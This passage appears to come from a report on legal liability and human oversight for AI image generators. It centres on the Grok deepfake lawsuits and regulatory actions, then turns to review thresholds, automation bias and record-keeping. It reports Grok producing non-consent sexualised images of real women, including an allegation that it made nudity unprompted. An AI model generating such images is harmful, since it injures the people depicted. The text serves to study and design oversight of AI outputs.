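The Times made a more cautious estimate. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women, which is still about 200,000 a day. The total matters mainly to governments, which may seek a penalty for each violation, while an individual claimant needs to prove only the images of herself.

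### Negligence and defective design

X's safety team responded in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In a later lawsuit, xAI described Grok as a "neutral" tool and argued that every image results from the user's prompts and directions. The argument has some force, because no one would have had a fake picture of a particular woman if nobody had asked for it. However, the company chose Grok's safeguards, so a court can hold both it and the user liable, and there is no responsibility gap in which no one can fairly bear the blame.

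In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of damage the law recognises. The user's wrongdoing makes causation harder to prove, because a company is not usually liable for someone else's crime unless it should have foreseen and guarded against it. xAI could more easily argue that it had no reason to foresee the first such picture than those it posted a week later, after a worldwide outcry. The victim may also struggle to prove damage, since many courts are reluctant to compensate for distress without a physical injury.

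A product defect claim focuses on the product rather than the company's behaviour. In much of the United States, the claimant must show that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a feasible safer design, and that the defect caused the injury. US courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, has sued xAI, alleging that Grok altered photographs of her to remove her clothing and put her in sexualised, bikini-style images. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk-linked AI Grok faces lawsuit over alleged explicit deepfakes*, she claims that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and that xAI has created a public nuisance. The nuisance claim is unusual because public nuisance law developed for harms to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted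 river. A private person normally has to show that she suffered in a different way from everyone else.

Women who allege that Grok made sexualised images of them have brought a proposed class action in California that directly challenges the company's argument about users' choices. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports their allegation that Grok's "spicy" mode, a setting that allowed nudity, would almost always produce a woman naked from the waist up even if the user had not asked for nudity. If they can prove this, the company will find it hard to argue that those pictures came only from the user's instructions.

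So far, the reported rulings have mainly concerned where the cases will be heard. On 28 September 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). St. Clair sued in New York, and xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service, which it says require all disputes to be heard there. On 20 October, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the company's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). None of these rulings decides whether Grok was defective or whether xAI owes anyone compensation for an image.

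### Immunity for hosts in the United States

In the United States, claimants may also be blocked by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from many claims about content that other people supply. A company that relies on it must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and that someone else provided that content. If a user makes a fake nude with another company's software and uploads it to X, X will often have this defence.

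Whether the defence covers Grok's own pictures is unsettled. Under the statute, a company that helps create or develop content, even "in part", counts as a provider of that content and cannot claim immunity for it. xAI could reply that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction. That seems a weak answer, because the photograph was harmless and xAI's software added the harmful part, the fake body. Salvaggio notes that some people want to extend the immunity to generative AI, while those who wrote the law disagree.

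Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 immunity by suing over a product's design. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes a Rhode Island case in which a man falsely accused in anonymous tips sued the service that passes such tips to the police, alleging defective design and inadequate warnings. In August 2025 the judge let his claims continue, reasoning that they did not treat the company as a publisher. The blog's author thinks the ruling was clearly wrong, because deciding to leave a message up is also a publisher's decision.

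The lawsuits over social media addiction provide some further support. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end one of these cases before trial, although the companies had relied heavily on Section 230 (Batt, 2026, *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity*). The claimants there blame features that they say keep young people hooked whatever the content. St. Clair's complaint is about the content itself, so that reasoning helps her less, and she may do better to argue that xAI created the pictures.

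### Privacy and data protection

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London in early June 2026 over sexualised images and videos of her. According to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026), this is the first claim in English law over the generation of deepfakes. She seeks damages for alleged misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Her lawyers say that the images resulted from Grok's design, not a glitch.

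To succeed on misuse of private information, the claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs her interest against freedom of expression. The company denies the claim. According to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, it argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

The defence has some logic, since an invented naked body reveals no fact about Asato's own. But in 2006 the Court of Appeal rejected a simpler version of it in a case about a book on the Canadian singer Loreena McKennitt, holding that information can be private whether or not it is true. The book's readers might have believed what it said about her, whereas viewers of a Grok picture may know that it is fake. The judge will therefore have to decide whether privacy law protects only against exposure or also against being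 publicly stripped in a picture that nobody believes is real. No reported judgment has settled this.

Data protection may give her a stronger case. She would have to show that the company decided how and why to process her personal data, that it broke a rule when it did, and that this caused her damage, which can include distress. The software began with a real photograph of an identifiable woman, even if the finished picture is fictitious. The company could still argue that the user decided how and why to process that photograph.

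The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, weakened that kind of argument in December 2025. An advertisement on a Romanian classified-advertising site had falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs. The court held the site's operator responsible under data protection law, together with the advertiser. It said the operator should have identified advertisements with such sensitive data before publication and checked that the person shown had agreed, and that the EU's immunity for hosts did not excuse it. The judgment does not bind British courts and concerned a marketplace rather than a chatbot, but it is hard to see why a company that makes a picture should have lighter duties than one that only displays it.

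Data protection law is also the most promising route for the travel agency's customer, who was shown on a hotel terrace with a drink in her hand. She does not need to prove that the picture was sexual or damaged her reputation. The agency chose to use her photograph in an advertisement, so it would have to show a lawful reason, such as her consent.

### Consumer protection

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in their own state courts in November 2026, the first American states to do so over Grok. Under their consumer protection laws, they have to show that the companies misled the public or otherwise traded unfairly, but they don't have to prove what happened to any particular victim.

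Both states allege that the companies promoted Grok as safe while marketing "spicy mode" and failing to install adequate safeguards. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report carried by HeadTopics, Virginia alleges that most major developers had built their products so that users could not produce sexualised images. It also alleges that Grok's system prompt told it to "assume good intent". Virginia argues that when xAI limited image generation to paying users in January, it "simply made that generation profitable" without stopping the abuse. The state wants a court order to stop the practices, a penalty for each wilful violation and the return of the money the companies made from them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

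The company replies that the users who made such images broke its terms and deliberately worked around its safeguards. It also says that automated software screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and every image afterwards, Gantert reports. If so, the company had a chance to stop each image, which fits poorly with its description of Grok as a neutral tool. If the screening regularly misses what customers would expect it to catch, the states can cite the company's reassurances as further evidence that it misled people.

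A consumer protection suit can reach a company's whole business without thousands of victims having to go to court. But the penalties normally go to the state, so a woman whose picture Grok altered may receive nothing, especially if she never had an account and so was never a customer.

The same kind of law would help the subscriber who booked the hotel without a pool. Most countries prohibit businesses from advertising with false pictures, and it makes little difference whether a photographer or an image generator produced them.

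### Making the user pay

xAI has tried to pass the cost of some claims to its users. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

Another suit concerns an Arkansas photographer who, police allege, used Grok to turn ordinary portraits of children, many of them his clients, into sexual images. He has pleaded not guilty to more than 200 charges. Families have sued xAI. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* reports that xAI then sued the photographer under an indemnity clause in its terms of service, which requires a user to cover the company's costs if his conduct leads to claims against it. xAI wants him to pay for its defence against the families and any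 later lawsuits over his conduct.

xAI says it reported the photographer to the American centre for missing and exploited children on 23 April, and that the report led to his arrest. It also alleges that he continued uploading photographs until 30 April. If both dates are right, he kept uploading for a week after the company had identified the activity, and the families' lawyers will presumably ask why.

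An indemnity clause determines whether the company or its user bears the cost. Victims never agreed to it, so they can still sue the company. The company can then recover only what the user can pay, which is unlikely to be much if the user faces prison and several lawsuits. The company must also show that the user accepted the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned the clause that sends disputes to Texas, but a user could raise the same objection to the indemnity. A business that plans to rely on such a clause should at least make users read and accept it.

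xAI has gone to court against a state as well. In July, Gantert reports, it sued to block a Minnesota law aimed at AI tools that create fake nudes. The company behind such a tool can face a penalty of up to $500,000 every time someone unlawfully opens, downloads or uses it.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make European law clearer on whether AI is a product by expressly including software and AI systems. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into its own law. It does not cover the Grok images of January 2026, which fall under the 1985 directive and ordinary national law. However, its preamble treats a system that an update has substantially modified as newly marketed at the time of the change, so a generator already in use may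 later come under the new rules.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given how people can be expected to use it. The image generator counts as a product, but an individual image does not, because it is only information.

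The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving a complicated system. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. So the manufacturer of a defective generator could not avoid liability by blaming the user's prompt, although it could argue that its safeguards were adequate and the generator was not defective.

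The directive excludes many of the harms that multimodal systems cause. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A patient could claim if a radiology tool's defect led to an untreated bleed, and a victim of a fake nude could claim for diagnosed depression, but not for humiliation or invasion of privacy alone. The hotel guest and the avatar's customer lost only money, so they would have to claim under contract, misrepresentation or consumer protection law.

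The main defendant is the manufacturer, a term that also covers a company that puts its own name on a product someone else developed. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. An agency that only uses an image generator is ordinarily not liable under the directive.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who sues for negligence over an AI output in the EU therefore depends on national rules and still faces most of the difficulty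 of proving what caused the output.

### The ban on systems for intimate images

The AI Act's ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, the ban also covers video and audio, and it includes sexually explicit activity as well as "intimate parts". Consent must be explicit, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The ban applies to those who use such a system as well as those who market it.

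The ban also covers general image generators. Providers may not market them in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against the creation of this material, such as tools that detect abuse, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. The ban depends on realism and consent, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that viewers knew the picture was fake. However, a picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show "intimate parts", and many of the pictures in the 3 million estimate may have been no more explicit than that. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

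Violating the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities that enforce the ban or go directly to court. The ban may be hard to apply to small operators. On the day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta, through which people find such apps, how they keep them off their services.

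### Investigations by regulators

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and they can demand internal documents that most claimants would struggle to obtain. Their fines do not compensate anyone, but their findings can help victims prove a breach in court. Several regulators have opened cases about Grok, but none had announced a final decision on the pictures by early December 2026.

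Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act. It has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators handled the reports. In October it announced that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had complied. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

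Ireland's Data Protection Commission has opened a formal inquiry into X over Grok's sexualised images. In the United States, California's attorney general is investigating, and the city of Baltimore has sued under its consumer protection ordinance, as Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reports. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January.

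The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to assess the risk, without having to decide who was to blame for any particular picture.

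## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

At the height of the Grok scandal in January 2026, the chatbot posted almost half a million images a day. Reviewing each for one minute would have taken more than 8,000 hours a day. A company producing that many outputs cannot have people review them all, but it can decide in advance which ones they must see. It has to sort outputs by the harm they could do, choose a degree of oversight for each class, write a rule for when an output goes to a person, and make sure that person can reject it.

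### Sorting outputs by harm

Severity is how badly an output could hurt people and how many it could reach. Reversibility is how completely the organisation could undo the damage once it found out. The travel agency can replace a false picture on its website in a minute, but it cannot recall the same picture from 10,000 inboxes. Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the error. The investment firm can easily refund €420, but only to customers who realise that the avatar misquoted the fee.

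An organisation has to sort classes of output, because ranking individual outputs would mean looking at each one first. The classes must therefore depend on things that software can recognise before release, such as whether an uploaded photograph contains a face, whether a text gives a dose of medicine, or whether the output goes to one person or a whole mailing list. For the systems described so far, the result might look like this:

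| Class of output | Could the organisation undo the harm? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | No, because others may have copied the image | Software blocks the image, and no reviewer can release it |
| AI-drafted reports on head scans | Often not, because a missed bleed can kill | A radiologist reviews every report before release |
| Advertisements that show a recognisable person | Partly, by withdrawing the advertisement and apologising | An employee checks every picture against a record of consent |
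| Hotel pictures without people | Mostly, through corrections and refunds | A reviewer sees the pictures that software flags |
| Decorative backgrounds for greeting cards | Yes | Monitoring after release, or none |

Sometimes an organisation cannot afford enough reviewers for a class of outputs that needs a person to review every one. It then has to restrict what the system accepts, as OpenAI did when it launched Sora without uploads of photorealistic people, or give up that use. Moving the class to lighter oversight to save money defeats the purpose of sorting outputs by how much review they need.

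### The rule that sends an output to a person

The rule for choosing which outputs a person reviews should not rely on the judgement of whoever wants the output published, since that person usually has a deadline. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (intelligent user interfaces), describe an automatic rule for software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language, for example for patients with cognitive disabilities. The software scores each draft for readability, faithfulness to the original and factual consistency. It holds the draft for mandatory review if a score breaches its threshold, if the text contains a safety-critical passage, or if uncertainty is high. For instance, a draft goes to a reviewer when its dose contradicts the patient's medication data or when it omits a known warning. The software also records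 which signal triggered the review, which passage was involved and what kind of expert has to resolve the problem.

Scores catch only the faults they measure, and an uncertainty score misses the errors that a model makes confidently. A trigger based on content is cruder but harder to get past, because it sends every instruction that contains a dose to a reviewer, whatever its score. The travel agency could likewise send every picture made from a customer's photograph to a reviewer.

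Supervisors in this design watch the totals and adjust the thresholds, for example when reviewers keep overruling the software on the same point. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no user study, so it is not yet clear how well its scores match the judgement of patients or doctors. Totals of held drafts are also little help in finding faults in the drafts that were sent without review, so an organisation needs to sample those too.

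### Time, information and the power to refuse

A reviewer has to recognise a fault before acting on it. Gaube and colleagues break recognition down into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. For the advertisement with the customer on the terrace, a good review screen would show the finished picture and caption, the original photograph, the employee's request, the rewritten prompt, a real photograph of the terrace, and the customer's consent or a notice that there is none.

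Acting on a fault requires permission, skill and willingness. Gaube and colleagues add that the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances, given its effort, its cost and how often it is needed. Refusing an output should therefore be no harder for the reviewer than approving it. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a five-minute form, or if a manager counts the items each person clears per hour, the organisation is encouraging approval. If the reviewer runs out of time, the output should stay unpublished.

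The organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the time a proper check takes. A reviewer who spends six hours of a shift looking at images, at one minute each, can check 360. If 700 arrive for review during that shift, the organisation needs a second reviewer or a narrower rule for which images a person reviews.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes part of this procedure a legal duty from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The main provision, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies mostly to providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system,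 specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
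- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

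The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Some deployers, including public bodies and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

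Except for biometric matches, neither article specifies which outputs a person must review. A hospital could give a radiologist full authority to override a tool without deciding whether he reads every report or one in fifty. The escalation rule that Jerry and colleagues propose addresses that question.

The articles are weakest on automation bias. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. Deployers control much of that context, including workloads and targets. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might cover these, but the article does not define the term. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers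 of AI agents to do more, including rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and preserving the skills that automation would otherwise erode.

Neither article ordinarily applies to the travel agency's image generator, but the agency can still follow both. Human review can have a different legal effect outside the high-risk rules. A deployer does not have to label AI text on matters of public interest if the text has been reviewed and the deployer takes editorial responsibility for it.

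### Reviewing 100,000 images a day

Suppose an image service produces 100,000 images a day, of which 200 are harmful. A filter scores every image and flags those above a threshold. At its current threshold, it flags 180 of the harmful images, or 90%, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,800, which is 1,996. Reviewers receive 2,176 images. At one minute each, they need about 36 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 100,000. If they stop 85% of the harmful images they see, they stop 153, and 47 still reach users. The filter missed 20 of these, and reviewers approved the other 27.

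Only one flagged image in twelve is harmful, so the reviewers spend most of their time releasing harmless images. In this example, blocking every flagged image without review would reduce the number of harmful images reaching users from 47 to 20 a day, but it would also block 1,996 legitimate ones. Letting more harmful images through to avoid blocking legitimate ones may be reasonable for hotel pictures, but not for sexual images of children, so a service should not let its reviewers release images flagged as such.

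Lowering the threshold sends reviewers more of the harmful images but also many more harmless ones. The table below compares three thresholds, using invented error rates, with having people review everything. It assumes that in all four cases reviewers stop 85% of the harmful images they see.

| Threshold | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Review time per day | Harmful images that reach users |
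|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 (80%) | 499 (0.5%) | 11 hours | 64 |
| Medium | 180 (90%) | 1,996 (2%) | 36 hours | 47 |
| Low | 196 (98%) | 9,980 (10%) | 170 hours | 33 |
| None: people review everything | 200 (all) | 99,800 (all) | 1,667 hours | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about an hour and a half of work for each additional harmful image stopped. Going from medium to low adds about ten hours per image, and going from low to reviewing everything adds about 440 hours. Even when people review everything, 30 harmful images get through, because reviewers make mistakes too.

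The service can set a different threshold for each class. It could decide that stopping a fabricated picture of a real person committing a crime is worth ten hours of work, but that stopping an invented swimming pool is not.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

The 85% is the least certain number in this calculation. Experiments suggest that it depends heavily on which suggestion the reviewer has already seen from the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what was presented as an AI system. All the suggestions for the first ten X-rays were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the score fell from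 82% to 46%. A hospital would probably not keep using a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, but reviewers might trust a more accurate tool more, which could make its rare errors harder to catch.

Police officers can also trust automated systems too readily. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Green also distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. At an image service, staff may make an omission error by assuming that an unflagged image is safe, and a reviewer may make a commission error by blocking a harmless image because the filter flagged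 it.

A machine's verdict can also help reviewers. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) showed real and fabricated videos to more than 15,000 people online. People and the leading detection software were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the software's prediction were more accurate than either people or software alone, although a wrong prediction often made them less accurate. It makes sense for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the filter's score. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to make a preliminary decision improved results.

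People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in displays that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The study involved no AI, but it bears directly on the choice of threshold. At the medium setting in the table, one flagged image in twelve is harmful, and at the low setting about one in fifty-two. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 85% to 70% at the low setting, 63 harmful images would reach users, compared with 47 at the medium setting, even though the service would be paying for almost five times as much review. The low setting lets fewer harmful images through only if reviewers still stop more than 78% of the ones they see.

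In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tried to tell real voices from synthetic ones. They identified the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The participants were ordinary listeners, and spotting a fake voice is a different task from spotting a harmful image. Still, if reviewers in the example stopped 73% of the harmful images instead of 85%, about 69 a day would reach users.

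Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a slower effect, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in. A radiologist who spends years correcting AI drafts may become worse at reading a scan without one.

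The evidence about people who approve requests out of habit is less exact. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it and watched it run. To save effort, they also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its automated tests as correct. The researchers conclude that the developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Interviews cannot establish how many errors the developers missed, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. But most of the developers were highly experienced, and the researchers expect people who understand these systems less to have more trouble.

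Reviewers may approve most requests because most are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that they are inattentive. The image service can test their attention by mixing known harmful images into the queue and counting how many they stop. It should run this test both at the start of the shift and late in it, and measure each class of harm separately. The measured rate can replace the assumed 85%.

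Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Changes to the work, such as shorter sessions and having reviewers record a judgement before they see the score, seem more promising, but the service would have to measure whether they help.

### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

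Green draws the more radical conclusion that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms call for. He examined 41 laws, official guidance documents and other policies, of which twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. People follow bad advice, and when they depart from an algorithm's advice, they are usually wrong. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

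If that is right, a policy that allows a doubtful algorithm if a person oversees it leaves most of the danger in place. The condition also makes the algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can point to the overseer when anyone objects. Green calls this a false sense of security. His main example is a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' freedom to overrule the program, and upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change decisions, so the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to do so.

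Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The system's suppliers blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to put such a system into use. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but an oversight policy goes further by creating a job whose holder will take the blame.

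Green wants public bodies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it. If they lack that evidence, he thinks they should keep the algorithm out of the decision rather than let it decide alone.

One reply to Green is that his evidence comes largely from predictions that an overseer cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. Reviewers can check many faults in images. For example, a reviewer with a photograph of the real hotel can see that the pool is invented. Green considers oversight an almost impossible job partly because governments adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, and then ask those people to correct them. In the worked example, by contrast, a person can easily see that most of the filter's 1,996 false alarms are harmless. *When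 combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to improve on both. A person is therefore worth adding when she can judge the particular fault better than the AI can.

Another reply is that Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore counts for less against staff who study outputs in bulk and can withdraw a system. Gaube and colleagues, who cite his work, accept that oversight can be impossible in some settings, so they spread it over several layers and document each one. When they tried their template on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would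 each leave the work to the other. They tested whether the template was practical but did not test whether it reduced harm.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, and that the final law does not accept human oversight as an excuse for a bad system. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. However, the articles on oversight do not require a deployer to measure or publish how often its overseers catch errors. A hospital or an employer could comply on paper with a reviewer who approves almost everything.

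The image service has good reason to keep its reviewers, who rescue almost 2,000 legitimate pictures a day. But its director should not cite them as proof that the service is safe unless she knows how many of the planted images they stopped last month. Otherwise, she should assume there are no reviewers when deciding whether to release the system.

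## Keeping records from training data to published output

The image service's director can count the planted images her reviewers stopped last month only if the service recorded their decisions. Records matter even more when a harmful picture gets through, because agreeing in advance who answers for each stage of production is of little use if nobody can tell at which stage the picture went wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that organisations using language models routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced a given output.

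### From training data to change log

The people who collect or buy training data should document it, mainly for the engineers who will train a model on it. A well-known format is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It covers why the data was collected, what it contains, how it was obtained and which uses suit it. For photographs, the most important entries are the licence and the consent of the people shown. For voice recordings, the most important is the speaker's contract. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company that trained an advisory chatbot on 42,000 expert examples but could name the source of only 67% of them. The rest came from a contractor with no documented quality process. If a business had the same gap in its records for an image generator's training pictures, it could not find out whether the people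 in about a third of them had consented.

The developer of a large model publishes a summary of its training data. A photographer who suspects that a developer used her work can check the summary for the websites and collections it drew on, but she will not find a list of individual pictures. Businesses that build on the model also rely on the summary. Paul and Nandy argue that such a business should check that the developer has published a summary and document what it adds itself, such as its own training examples and the files the system searches. It does not have to document billions of items it never handled.

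Developers also publish cards for customers, regulators and journalists. A model card, a format from 2019, lists a model's intended uses, known limits and test results, which sometimes include measurements of bias. A system card covers the finished product and its safeguards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, includes results from tests with hostile prompts. The travel agency can use such results to compare generators, but the card does not record what happened to the agency's own advertisement.

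A developer's change log is a dated list of new versions that lets customers check whether the model is still the one they tested. A deployer needs its own change log too, because much of what shapes an output lies outside the model. The company with the advisory chatbot rebuilt its collection of reference documents three times in six weeks, and over that period the chatbot's rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so the developer's change log would not have helped. The travel agency should likewise record the date whenever it edits a prompt template, changes a filter threshold or replaces its hotel photographs.

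### Tracing one advertisement

The output log covers single outputs. Software writes it automatically, for whoever later has to establish what happened to one picture. Suppose the travel agency's customer, who does not drink, complains about the advertisement that shows her on the hotel terrace with a glass of wine. The agency finds this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's September release, with its settings |
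| User prompt | "Put her on the terrace at sunset with a drink in her hand," from an employee's account |
| Uploaded image | A holiday photograph that the customer had attached to a thank-you email |
| Rewritten prompt | The same scene, with "a large glass of red wine" |
| Retrieved sources | Two photographs from the hotel's website |
| Filter scores | 0.02 for the request, 0.03 for the picture; the filter blocks at 0.50 |
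| Reviewer and decision | A marketing assistant approved it after four seconds; consent record: none found |
| Marking applied | A machine-readable sign of AI origin in the generated file, but not in the newsletter's copy |
| Place and time of publication | Customer newsletter, 14 October 2026, 9.00 |

The agency traces the picture back from the newsletter. The assistant approved it although her screen showed no consent record. The filter scores were low, but the filter did not malfunction, because it does not check consent. The employee made the first mistake when he uploaded a photograph from a private email without asking, and the assistant then missed it. He had asked for "a drink," and the rewriting software changed this to wine. Without a record of the rewritten prompt, the agency would probably have blamed him for the wine too.

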